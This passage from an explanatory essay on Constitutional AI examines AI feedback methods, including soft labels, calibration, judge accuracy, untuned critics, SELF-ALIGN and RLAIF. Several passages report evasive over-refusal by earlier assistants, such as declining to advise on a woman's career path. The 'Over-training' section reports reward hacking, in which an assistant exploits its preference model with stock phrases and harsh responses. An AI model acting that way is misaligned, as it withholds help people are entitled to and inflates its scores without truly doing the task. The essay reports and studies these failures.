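e^(−1.2) / (e^(−1.2) + e^(−2.0)) ≈ 0.301 / 0.436 ≈ 0.69.

The target for B is 0.31. The feedback model assigned the remaining 56% of its probability to other continuations, which the calculation excludes. A base model can therefore supply a usable label even if it would have generated rambling text.

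### Why soft labels worked better

The 0.69 is a soft label, whereas a hard label would be 1 and show only that A was preferred. Anthropic tried both and got much better results with soft labels.

The preference-model loss shows what changes. With a target t for response A, the loss from the first section becomes

loss = −t log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − t) log σ(r_B − r_A).

If t is 0.69, the loss is lowest when σ(r_A − r_B) is also 0.69, which happens when A's score is 0.8 higher than B's. That gap equals the difference between −1.2 and −2.0, so the preference model learns the strength of the feedback model's preference as well as its direction. If t is 1, the second term disappears and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Training then pushes the scores apart just as hard for a pair that the feedback model rated nearly equal as for a pair with a clear winner.

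Keeping the strength of a preference helps only if it reflects how likely the model is to be right. The usual test is calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, answers it gives a 69% probability are right about 69% of the time. In 100 such comparisons, hard labels would mark the favoured response as better every time and be wrong about 31 times, without showing which labels were doubtful. Anthropic suspected that its soft labels did better because they were fairly well calibrated, and a check against comparisons ranked by its researchers supported this.

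Anthropic had evidence for this from earlier in the year. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested the company's pretrained models, with up to 52 billion parameters, on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The largest were well calibrated when the question listed its options with letters. Without a list, a model splits probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", although they are the same answer. FLAN's OPTIONS suffix addressed the same problem. Calibration also improved with model size and with worked examples. The A-or-B question combined lettered options, a large model and worked examples.

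Kadavath and colleagues found that RLHF models, by contrast, looked miscalibrated. On several tests, they mostly corrected this by dividing the log-probabilities by a constant, called the temperature, before normalising them. With a temperature of 2, for example, −1.2 and −2.0 become −0.6 and −1.0, and the label falls from 0.69 to 0.60.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation for the difference. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but gets only 60% of them right. It could reduce its pretraining loss by lowering its confidence on those questions, and pretraining should find such an easy improvement. Reinforcement learning rewards high-scoring answers and doesn't push the model towards accurate probabilities in this way. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this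 kind remains, but they partly assume that pretraining finds these improvements.

Their experiments fit the explanation. In one, the base version of Mistral-7B, an open model, and a version with supervised fine-tuning were both better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate preference model. So the poorer calibration may come from training on preferences rather than from learning to follow instructions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar loss of calibration from instruction tuning in general. Across six models, the tuned versions were 3.7% more accurate than the base versions, but their calibration error was 13.1% higher. That comparison doesn't separate supervised fine-tuning from preference training.

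A pretrained model was therefore more than a stopgap for this step. Anthropic doesn't cite calibration as its reason for the choice, but the helpful-only model would probably have needed a temperature adjustment to produce equally good soft labels. Tuned judges may also carry another risk. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when they see it as their own output than when a user supplies the same answer.

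### Labels with written reasoning

Anthropic also tried having the feedback model reason in writing before choosing, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. For this it used the helpful-only model, which typically wrote better reasoning than the pretrained one. Anthropic formatted the input as a conversation with hand-written examples, and the model's reply began with "Let's think step-by-step". In one example, the options are two outlines for an essay on the fall of Rome, and the second is chosen because the user had asked for numbered sections.

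When the model writes out its reasoning first, the soft label no longer reflects its uncertainty about the comparison. The reasoning usually ends by naming the better option, and after a sentence like "Therefore, option (B) is the best response", the next-token probability of B is close to 1. Even if the model would favour B in only seven out of ten attempts, each attempt gives a label near 0 or 1. Averaging over many attempts would recover a label of about 0.7, but the model would have to write out its reasoning many times for each of the 182,831 pairs.

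Anthropic chose an easier fix: clamping the labels, which moves any value outside a set range to the nearest end. Without clamping, the trained assistant learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the labels to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% helped more. The loss above is lowest when the preference model's two scores differ by about 4.6 for a label of 0.99, but by only about 0.4 for a label clamped to 0.6.

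Clamping makes nearly every label either 0.4 or 0.6, which removes most of the information about how strongly one response is preferred. That information had made the pretrained model's labels useful. The clamped labels still record which response is preferred, which the reasoning had made more accurate, and they keep the preference model from becoming overconfident about it.

### From labels to an assistant

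Anthropic trained one preference model on the 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning starting from SL-CAI. The method has a first stage, which produces SL-CAI, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model sometimes produces, and a helpful-only model rarely produces thoughtful refusals. SL-CAI already produced them often, so reinforcement learning needed less exploration to find them.

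The reinforcement learning runs needed many more prompts, and models wrote most of these too. Anthropic added 491,142 harmful requests and 474,300 ordinary ones to the existing sets, for a total of about 1.28 million prompts, of which people had written about 14%.

### How accurate the AI judges were

Before relying on AI labels, the team tested whether language models could identify the better of two responses. Askell and colleagues had written 221 such comparisons in 2021, but models could now get well over 90% of them right, so Anthropic added 217 harder ones, for a total of 438. The new comparisons were mostly about subtle kinds of harm, and included cases where a helpful and harmless reply should be preferred to an evasive one.

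The team gave them to pretrained and helpful-only models as multiple-choice questions, and compared the results with those of preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The preference models still did better, but the language models improved steadily with size, and the trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would catch up. The larger models were significantly more accurate when they reasoned in writing, and averaging over five attempts improved accuracy slightly more.

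Anthropic's researchers decided the right answers to these questions, so the test measures agreement with the people who also wrote the principles. That should have favoured a judge that follows principles over a preference model trained on crowdworkers' choices, especially since those crowdworkers had often rewarded evasive answers. The preference models still scored higher, so in December 2022 the AI judges were good enough to be useful but not yet as good as a model trained on human labels.

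In a second test, which used no principles, the team asked models to classify 254 conversations that two people had independently rated as either completely harmless or as harmful as possible. Worked examples and written reasoning both improved accuracy considerably. The models had no training for this task and no human feedback, so much of their ability to recognise harm must have come from pretraining.

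### What crowdworkers preferred

To evaluate the finished assistants, crowdworkers held conversations with two models at a time and picked the better response at each turn. The team collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 saved versions of the models. They used these comparisons to calculate scores under Elo, a rating system from chess. Alexander explains that a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

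SL-CAI was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than the helpful-and-harmless one, and less helpful than either. After reinforcement learning with AI labels, the assistant was significantly more harmless than all three. The version trained on labels with written reasoning was slightly more harmless still, but slightly less helpful. In its policy memo, Anthropic calls the result a win-win, both more helpful and more harmless than standard RLHF. The research paper makes the more careful claim that the new models were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness.

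The new assistant was also almost never evasive. When asked about the best career path for a woman, the helpful-and-harmless model replied that it was unable to respond, while the new one listed several fields and recommended following one's interests. InstructGPT had invented several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, but the new assistant treated the question as a joke and advised against eating socks.

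Surprisingly, less accurate labels produced a more harmless model. A change in the instructions to crowdworkers probably explains part of this. In these tests, workers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The helpful-and-harmless model was trained with human labels collected earlier, when workers had no such instruction and often favoured evasive responses. It was therefore tested against a different standard from the one it was trained on, and its harmlessness score fell late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. It had also started reinforcement learning from a pretrained model, without the first stage that produced SL-CAI.

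The result is good evidence that AI labels can train a harmless assistant, but weak evidence that they are better than human labels collected for the same goal. It also illustrates that AI labels are easier to revise. When Anthropic decided that evasiveness was a fault, it could correct the AI data by rewriting some principles and running the feedback model again, whereas correcting the human data would have required tens of thousands of new labels.

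A separate measure depends less on that change. Anthropic trained a model to predict crowdworkers' ratings of how harmful a conversation was, on a scale from 0 to 4, and applied it to responses to 64 held-out requests. The helpful-only model became more harmful as training went on, while the helpful-and-harmless model and both versions of the new assistant became less harmful.

### Over-training

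With too much reinforcement learning, the new assistant learned to exploit the preference model. Some responses were unnecessarily harsh, and others included stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". It gave one such response to a user who asked whether white people are superior to other races. Such a phrase presumably raises the harmlessness score of almost any answer, so the assistant learned to add it everywhere, just as Anthropic's earlier assistants had learned to recommend therapy.

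The team made some progress by rewriting the principles, for example by instructing the feedback model to avoid responses that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". Drawing a random principle for each comparison also made the preference model noticeably more robust than using the same one throughout. These judgements come from reading samples, not from a measured comparison.

Smaller models may be more fragile. Zhang's *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering* describes a 2025 attempt to apply the method to Llama 3-8B, which has less than a sixth as many parameters as Anthropic's largest model. Attempts to provoke harmful answers succeeded 42% of the time after training, down from 71%. But the model's helpfulness score fell from 6.05 to 5.46, and the final version collapsed. The project used DPO instead of Anthropic's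 reinforcement learning, so size may not be the only cause.

### Which model did what

The table gives each operation in the order in which Anthropic carried it out.

| Operation | Model | What the model had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Write extra harmful requests | Pretrained, with examples | Produce more text of the same kind |
| Answer the harmful requests | Helpful-only | Comply with a request |
| Critique each answer | Helpful-only, with examples | Find faults under a stated principle |
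| Revise each answer | Helpful-only, with examples | Rewrite a text as instructed |
| Answer ordinary requests | Helpful-only | Give a helpful answer |
| Learn from the results | Pretrained, becoming SL-CAI | Imitate the answers |
| Write pairs of responses | SL-CAI | Answer in more than one way |
| Label the pairs, main runs | Pretrained, with examples | Give calibrated probabilities to A and B |
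| Label the pairs, with reasoning | Helpful-only, with examples | Write an argument, then choose |

The helpful-only model and SL-CAI, which was trained on that model's output, wrote most of the text. A base model wrote the extra requests, which only required it to continue a pattern. In the main runs, a pretrained model produced the labels, which required it to compare two texts but not to write anything.

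Anthropic states that the first stage depends on instruction following but doesn't state this about the labels, which matches the division above. It describes the first stage as starting with a helpful RLHF model, "any model trained to follow instructions". At the end of the paper, it adds that this stage "bootstraps" the model's instruction-following abilities so that it can critique and revise its own responses. This supports the first premise for half of the method. The word "any" also matters for the third premise, since it would cover models such as Flan-T5 that were trained on academic datasets, but Anthropic didn't try one.

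Anthropic removed the large set of human choices about which responses were more harmful, but the method still used human labels. The final preference model was still trained on the 135,296 human helpfulness comparisons, and the helpful-only model had also learned from human helpfulness comparisons. People also wrote the original red-team requests, the principles and the worked examples. The abstract describes the list of principles as the only human oversight, but the body of the paper counts the worked examples as part of the constitution. The body's description is more accurate, because several of those examples show a harmful answer and explain what is wrong with it.

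Anthropic expected that developers could also remove the remaining human feedback and get helpfulness and instruction following "starting from only a pretrained LM and extensive prompting", but it left the experiment for future work.

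## Can a model critique, revise and judge without instruction tuning?

Constitutional AI used a tuned model to write critiques and revisions and a pretrained model to judge responses. This might mean that writing needs instruction tuning and judging doesn't, or only that Anthropic picked whichever model worked best for each task. Other researchers have tested untuned models on these tasks, sometimes alongside a tuned model of the same size.

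### Judging

Six months before FLAN, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, tested whether pretrained models could recognise toxic text from a short description. They put a sentence in quotation marks, asked a question such as whether it contained a threat, and ended the prompt with "Answer:". They then compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word, normalised to sum to 1. Anthropic later compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" in the same way.

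"Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing" tested whether four sizes of GPT-2 and two of T5 could detect six attributes in text, including threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity. Google had fine-tuned the first public T5 models on many labelled tasks, so the paper used a later release without that training. For each attribute, the models judged 20,000 sentences generated by GPT-2, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the label from Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, did no better than guessing. The largest, with 1.5 billion, averaged 72.7% accuracy, and T5 with 11 billion averaged 87.3%.

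This was easier than choosing the less harmful of two replies, because the test used the sentences that Perspective API had rated most and least likely to have each attribute. The team also used 2,000 labelled examples to set the probability above which a "Yes" counted. Removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:" from the prompt severely hurt almost every model's performance. When the description was just "toxic language", with no definition, the larger models still did reasonably well but the smaller ones fell to chance, so a written principle works only if the model has already learned what its words mean.

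*Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) allows a more direct comparison of tuned and untuned judges. The team tested models on the roughly 200 comparisons from Askell and colleagues, in which the judge picks the more helpful, honest or harmless of two replies. The models included Meta's untuned LLaMA-65B, a copy of it tuned on Alpaca's data, and Dromedary, an assistant the team made by training LLaMA-65B on answers written under a list of principles.

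| Judge | Training after pretraining | All comparisons | Harmlessness only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | None | 77% | 71% |
| Alpaca-65B | 52,000 examples from text-davinci-003 | 79% | 76% |
| Dromedary-65B, before its last stage | Its base model's own principled answers | 85% | 91% |
| ChatGPT | Demonstrations and RLHF | 87% | 95% |

General instruction tuning improved the judge by two percentage points, or about four questions. Training on principled answers improved it more, mostly in harmlessness. Anthropic's preference model, trained on human comparisons, scored 86% overall, so the untuned judge was clearly worse than the best available judge but far better than chance.

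An instruction-tuned judge can also be poor. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), a follow-up to their 2022 work on revision, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues had an early InstructGPT model choose among five revised summaries by estimating how well each incorporated the feedback. People preferred its choice to a random one 56% of the time. Always picking the longest summary did better, at 65%.

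### Acting on a principle

To write under a principle, a model has to let the principle change its output, not just recognise a fault as a judge does. Early results on this were discouraging. *Ethical-Advice Taker* (Zhao, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) added ethical advice to reading-comprehension questions. In one item, an atheist man gets off a flight to visit a Buddhist man, and the question is who sneaked across the border illegally. The passage gives no reason to pick either man, so a model that follows advice against prejudice should rate them as equally likely. As controls, the team also tried advice to be prejudiced, which should increase the bias, and advice about an unrelated prejudice, which should change nothing.

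The main model was RoBERTa-large, which has about 350 million parameters and had been fine-tuned to find answers in a passage, not to follow instructions. It hardly responded to good or bad advice, and neither did the largest T5. After training on a few thousand examples about religion, RoBERTa followed new advice about religion and, to some extent, ethnicity, but the training had almost no effect on its response to advice about gender.

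*Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) attributes the disagreement between these two studies to model size. That can't be the whole explanation, because both studies used RoBERTa-large. Schick and colleagues gave it pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and it preferred the more stereotyped one 65.5% of the time. Using only the name of each type of bias, they reduced this to 58.8%, where 50% would mean no bias. T5 with 11 billion parameters was their best judge of toxicity.

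The difference probably lies in how they used the description. They put a sentence in front saying that the text contains, for example, a threat, and lowered the probability of every word that this sentence made more likely, rather than asking the model to avoid anything. This is the same correction that Schick and Schütze applied to GPT-2's sentence pairs. At the strongest setting, the share of GPT-2's continuations that Perspective API flagged fell from 39.4% to 17.6%, averaged over the six attributes. Human raters also found about half as many problems.

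Schick and colleagues explain why prompting a model with "The following text is not racist" might backfire. People usually write that sentence before text that somebody could mistake for racist, so a model that predicts likely text should move closer to the subject of racism after reading it. To a base model, a principle is evidence about what sort of text comes next, and stating it may make the text it is meant to prevent more likely.

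Zhao and colleagues had also given their models no natural way to comply, because the model had to pick an answer from the passage and couldn't reply that the passage didn't contain one. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) allowed that reply in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. In one question, a grandson and grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the model has to answer who was uncomfortable with the phone, or that it can't tell. They tested Anthropic's RLHF models at eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. At 22 billion parameters and above, asking the model not to rely on stereotypes reduced its bias. When the largest model also wrote out its reasoning, its bias score fell by 84%.

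Ganguli and colleagues think their result differs from that of Zhao and colleagues mainly because their models were much larger and had RLHF. They didn't separate the two causes, since even their least-trained models had 50 steps of RLHF. In one of their three experiments, where the model filled in pronouns for people in various occupations, further RLHF made no significant difference, so the model already had whatever it needed for that task by step 50. They also cite an earlier finding that a prompt reduced stereotyping in code-davinci-002, which OpenAI listed as a base model, though that prompt was more closely tailored to the test.

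*Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) is more pessimistic, arguing that models are neither morally sensitive nor able to use outside feedback effectively. It examines whether self-correction is inherent in language models, not what tuning adds, so it casts doubt on the quality of AI feedback more than it supports the first premise.

### Revising a text from written feedback

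*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* provides an unusually clean comparison of how well models revise text. Each model received a sentence containing up to ten offensive words and had to remove up to three specific ones. A program checked whether the result exactly matched the target, so a model that also deleted any other offensive word got no credit. The team tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT at four model sizes, which they had to estimate because OpenAI hadn't published them.

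| Approximate parameters | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

Scores depended heavily on model size and hardly at all on instruction tuning. The untuned model scored slightly higher at the largest size, but the gap could be chance because each score has a standard error of 1.3 points. When Scheurer and colleagues repeated the test in 2023, the scores at that size were 38.5% and 35.8%.

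The same researchers found a clear benefit from tuning when the models wrote summaries from scratch. Evaluators preferred GPT-3's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 19% of the time, and InstructGPT's 35% of the time. The contrast may arise because the original sentence in the editing task already determines most of the output, including where it should end. When writing a summary, the model has to work out the form and length itself, which untuned GPT-3 had also failed to do in *Unnatural Instructions*.

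Deleting named words is much simpler than rewriting advice on shoplifting, though. For revising summaries, the team used only InstructGPT. It incorporated at least one point from the written feedback 72% of the time, compared with 15% when it revised without seeing the feedback. In 2023 they again chose a tuned model for this job because it was tuned, even though it had no advantage on their own test. We therefore don't know how well untuned GPT-3 would have revised a summary. People also wrote all the feedback, so these experiments don't test whether a model can find the faults itself.

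### Finding the faults

Six months before Constitutional AI, OpenAI researchers studied that question in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022). They fine-tuned pretrained models on critiques that people had written. The models summarised one aspect of a passage, judged whether a summary had flaws, criticised it, and used the criticism to rewrite it. One passage was a story about a quiet king called Steve who does all the work himself. A summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom. After a critique that the setting is a video game, the rewritten summary mentioned Minecraft.

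The critiques helped people find flaws. Saunders and colleagues asked some labelers to write summaries with a well-hidden flaw and others to check them. The checkers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with a model's critiques and 27% of the time without them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. Small models gained little or nothing from revising. Saunders and colleagues concluded that models had "only recently reached a scale where critiquing on realistic tasks is possible".

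All of these models were trained to criticise summaries, so the study doesn't include an untuned critic. It does include an InstructGPT-style model built from the same pretrained model but without that training. Its critiques were less helpful than the specialised model's, but the team called them "surprisingly helpful". General instruction tuning can therefore produce a usable critic, at least in a large model.

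Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model detects a flawed answer with how well it explains the flaw. They found no clear sign that explanation was catching up with detection as models grew, and suggested that even large models have relevant knowledge they don't put into their critiques. If so, asking for a single label can extract more of what a model has learned than asking for a written critique. This may partly explain why Anthropic could get useful labels from a pretrained model but only patchy critiques from a tuned one.

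Even poor critiques can help a model revise its answers, but better ones help more. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a model drafts an answer, then criticises and rewrites it up to four times, with no training. The method uses worked examples for each step, even with models that respond well to plain instructions. It raised ChatGPT's score for reversing the sentiment of a review from 11.4 to 43.2. The score was 31.2 with vague feedback and 0 with none. Anthropic had found that critiques made almost no difference for large models, possibly because its revision requests already specified what to remove.

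In mathematics the method barely improved ChatGPT's answers, mainly because the model missed most of its own errors despite its instruction tuning. Its feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems, but only about 75% of its answers were right, so it must have approved at least three quarters of its wrong answers. When Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures in mathematics and code, they attributed 94% to faulty feedback and 6% to faulty revision.

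Their results for two other models are more informative about the first premise. Vicuna-13B is a version of LLaMA tuned on about 70,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. It wrote good first drafts but couldn't reliably produce feedback in the required format. Even when the researchers supplied correct feedback, it often repeated its draft instead of revising it, or invented a conversation. Asked to make a glowing restaurant review negative, Vicuna did so, but then it returned an empty critique and an unhelpful one, and its final output praised a Las Vegas hotel. The researchers suspect that training on conversations made Vicuna worse at learning from worked examples. However, they used prompts designed for other models and think better ones might have helped.

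The other model was Codex (code-davinci-002), a base model. *Self-Refine* improved Codex's results on coding tasks by up to 13 percentage points. So a large untuned model succeeded at criticising and revising its own work where a smaller tuned one failed. Code is a favourable case because programmers publish a great deal of criticism and correction of it, so the result may not carry over to ethical faults. But it fits Madaan and colleagues' condition that a model needs "sufficient few-shot modeling or instruction-following abilities", since either ability is enough.

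### SELF-ALIGN: principles and an untuned model

In December 2022, Anthropic predicted that prompting alone could replace the human feedback used to train its helpful-only model. Five months later, Sun and colleagues tested a similar idea with SELF-ALIGN, a four-stage method they applied to LLaMA-65B.

1. LLaMA wrote the requests, using the Self-Instruct method and its 175 seed tasks. To get harder requests, the team added prompts for 20 types of question that a model is likely to get wrong, such as those about future events or the law. This produced about 367,000 requests.
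2. LLaMA answered each request with 16 principles and five worked examples in its input. Before each answer it wrote out some "internal thoughts", stating which principles applied. In one example, the user asks who the US president is in 2025. The thoughts note that the model's knowledge ends in 2021 and pick out the rules on candour and dated knowledge, and the answer admits the limit.
3. The team discarded poor answers and fine-tuned the original LLaMA on the remaining 259,000 or so, leaving out the principles, examples and thoughts. The model then had to give such answers unprompted.
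4. The new model's answers were often too short, and some recited Wikipedia without addressing the question. The team prompted it to write at length and trained LLaMA again on about 359,000 of the longer answers, a form of context distillation.

The resulting model was Dromedary. Sun and colleagues count fewer than 300 lines of human input, made up of 195 seed prompts, the 16 principles and the five examples. This count excludes 910 question-and-answer pairs, adapted from the Vicuna project, that trained the model to answer questions about its identity.

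On a test of common misconceptions, 72% of Dromedary's answers were true, up from 57% for LLaMA. Text-davinci-003 scored 60% and Vicuna 84%. GPT-4 rated Dromedary's answers to general requests above those of text-davinci-003 and Alpaca and below those of ChatGPT and Vicuna. The team did no human evaluation. The fourth stage made the answers fuller but lowered the model's accuracy at choosing between replies from 85% to 83%.

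This is the strongest evidence against the first premise. LLaMA had no instruction tuning or human preference data when it applied written principles to hundreds of thousands of requests, and its output was good enough to train an assistant that could compete with OpenAI's products of a few months earlier.

However, it doesn't refute the premise for every operation. LLaMA never criticised or revised a draft, because SELF-ALIGN applies the principles before the answer instead of after it. Sun and colleagues say that Anthropic's kind of self-critique "necessitates RLHF warm-up", but they give no experiment to support this and leave self-critique for future work. SELF-ALIGN also has to fit all the principles and examples into the input at once, which took about 1,800 tokens, while Constitutional AI needs only one principle for each critique.

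The five examples also deserve more credit than their length suggests, because the team had seen good assistants and knew what to demonstrate. One example begins an answer with "As an AI language model", a stock phrase of ChatGPT's, and the team took ideas for its principles from Constitutional AI and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Anyone trying this in 2021 would have had to work out the desired behaviour first, as Askell and colleagues did when they wrote their 14 conversations.

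### How much examples can replace

Other work supports the idea that a few examples can do much of what instruction tuning does. *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) tested the base version of Llama-2 on 300 open-ended requests and used GPT-4 to compare its answers with those of text-davinci-003.

| Model (13 billion parameters) | Wins against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 base, no examples | 11.4% |
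| Llama-2 base, about 11 random examples | 62.9% |
| Llama-2 base, about 9 relevant examples | 78.4% |
| Llama-2-chat, Meta's tuned version | 84.1% |

For each request, a search program picked the nine most relevant examples from a collection of 9,716, so the method relied on more data than nine examples. GPT-3.5-Turbo had written all the answers in the collection. The random examples are therefore the better measure of what a base model gains from seeing the format and style, and they account for most of the improvement. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* uses only three fixed examples.

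The base model was less reliable than these averages suggest. Against ChatGPT, a stronger opponent, it won or drew 38% of the time, compared with 58% for Llama-2-chat. When Han asked the base model for a brutal, foul-mouthed insult, it sometimes politely declined and sometimes obliged, perhaps because the retrieved examples included both refusals and ordinary answers. This inconsistency matters less when developers are generating training data, because they can discard bad answers before training. Sun and colleagues discarded nearly 30% of their generated answers.

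A very small amount of tuning can also be enough. Han's 300 requests came from LIMA, a 2023 project that tuned LLaMA-65B on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Hewitt and colleagues got much of the benefit with no instructions in the training data. These findings concern ordinary requests and don't measure how well a model writes critiques, but they make it less likely that a critic needs the huge task collections behind FLAN or T0.

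Examples can't make up for a weak model, though. With an older 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which had room for only about three examples, Han's win rate was 36.7%. The size a model needs also depends on when and how it was trained. GPT-3 with about 6.7 billion parameters could hardly revise a sentence, whereas the 2025 attempt to run Constitutional AI on Llama 3-8B made the model harder to provoke into harmful answers, although its final version collapsed. "Scale" in the older papers is best read as a rough measure of general ability.

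### What the base models had already read

All of this could be misleading if the "untuned" models had learned to behave like assistants from their pretraining text. The web now contains many conversations with ChatGPT and similar products, and some developers add instruction data during pretraining. A base model from 2025 or 2026 that writes a good critique after three examples might be reproducing what it learned from text generated by another developer's instruction-tuned model.

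The objection is strong for recent models, but it is weak for most of the evidence here because that evidence comes from older ones. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, before any assistant was widely used, and Google collected T5's text in 2019. These models supplied the toxicity results and the comparison on revision. The pretrained judge in Constitutional AI was also trained too early for its data to include ChatGPT's output. The case is slightly less certain for LLaMA because Meta released it in 2023, but its web crawls came from 2017 to 2020. Meta gives the cut-off for Llama-2's pretraining data as September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's launch.

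People were answering questions, editing drafts and criticising each other's writing online long before that, so a base model can learn these activities from forums and code reviews. But this is ordinary pretraining, and the premise is about what must be added to pretraining. A more serious gap is that none of the results here from clearly uncontaminated models covers critiques of harmful answers, the task for which Anthropic relied most on tuning.

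A model trained only on old texts would allow a stricter test. Suppose researchers pretrained a large model on books and newspapers from before 1930, then gave it a written principle, a few worked critiques and a draft to improve. If it wrote a sensible critique, it couldn't have copied the skill from a chatbot or an internet forum. A failure would be harder to interpret, because much less text survives from that period and the model might be weak as a result. Researchers would need to compare it with a model trained on the same amount of modern text, and instruction-tune a copy of each to see how much the tuning added.

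### Where the first premise holds

Every AI feedback method discussed here needs a model that can do a task described in words, even the one that puts yes-or-no questions to GPT-2. The model does not strictly need instruction tuning to do this. Untuned models have judged replies, edited text as instructed, criticised and corrected code, and answered requests under written principles.

Whether a model needs instruction tuning in practice depends on the task. Judging requires a capable model and a well-designed prompt, and general instruction tuning adds very little. The same seems true of simple revision, though the evidence comes from one artificial task. Tuning helps most when the model has to write free-form text and stop in the right place, but worked examples can provide much of the same help. For critiques of harmful answers, models of the 2022 generation probably do need instruction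 tuning in practice. Anthropic's helpful-only model needed five examples to keep critiques and revisions apart, and an untuned model is unlikely to have done better. This is an inference, because none of these studies compared tuned and untuned copies of one model on the same critique prompts.

In Constitutional AI, an instruction-tuned model wrote the critiques and revisions, but the labels in the main runs came from a model that was not instruction-tuned. The premise is therefore historically right about half of the method. SELF-ALIGN later avoided the critique stage altogether, so Anthropic's 2022 method was not the only workable route to AI feedback.

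## What generated data and AI feedback each contribute in later methods

Constitutional AI combined model-written answers with a model's judgements, and the second stage built on the first, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The second premise, that AI feedback needs a model that can produce usable training data, depends on their relative contributions. The premise is weak if a good judge is enough no matter who writes the prompts and answers. If most of the gain comes from better answers, much of what developers call AI feedback is distillation. From 2023, several teams ran experiments that help separate the two contributions.

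### Changing only the labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google ran the cleanest test of the AI judge, because they kept the prompts and response pairs the same and changed only the labels. They used summaries of Reddit posts from an OpenAI dataset and replies from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, all in pairs that people had already labelled, and had a language model label the same pairs again. They then trained one preference model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each for reinforcement learning from the same starting model.

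The judge was the largest version of PaLM 2, Google's main language model at the time, which had been instruction-tuned but not trained by reinforcement learning. The model being trained was the smallest version. As in Constitutional AI, the labels came from the judge's next-token probabilities, in this case for "1" and "2". Judges can favour a response because of its position, so the team presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. A response that gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second is labelled 0.6.

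| Result, as rated by people | Supervised model | Trained with human labels | Trained with AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the supervised model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the supervised model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The small differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, and people had no clear preference when they compared the two trained models directly. The AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

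The advantage in harmlessness calls for the same caution as Anthropic's result. The human labels reflected the crowdworkers' ideas of harm, and the AI judge may simply have applied a standard closer to the one Google's evaluators used.

When judging summaries, the largest PaLM 2 agreed with the human labels 78.0% of the time, a smaller version 73.8% and the smallest 62.7%. Guessing would give 50%. An earlier estimate of agreement between people on this dataset was 73% to 77%. But Lee and colleagues tested the models only on pairs where the human annotator had a strong preference. These pairs are presumably easier, so the 78% doesn't show that the model was as reliable as a person.

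Even the least accurate judge produced useful labels. When the smallest PaLM 2 model supplied the labels, people preferred the trained model's summaries to the supervised model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the largest judge. That difference could be due to chance, even though the smallest judge agreed with people 15 percentage points less often than the largest. A preference model trained on thousands of labels can average out errors that vary from pair to pair. Accuracy still seems to matter somewhat, because in a separate comparison of two trained models, the one trained on more accurate labels did significantly better.

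Lee and colleagues also tried a version with no preference model. During reinforcement learning, the judge rated each new response from 1 to 10, and the reward was based on the average rating weighted by probability:

s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10).

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of the scores 7 and 8, s is 7.5. The team then rescaled s to between −1 and 1.

For helpful dialogue, the judge in this version was an exact copy of the model at the start of training. People preferred the trained model's replies to the original's 66% of the time. Distillation from a stronger model can't explain this gain, because no stronger model wrote answers or scored them. But the judge was instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show that a base model could have done the same.

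### Models that supply almost everything: UltraFeedback and Zephyr

Google's researchers reused human-labelled datasets, which cover few kinds of request. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, built a much broader dataset by having models write both the answers and the scores. They collected 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. Some of these datasets were model-generated, and one was a later version of the FLAN collection, so tasks that academics had assembled for instruction tuning were reused as prompts for AI feedback.

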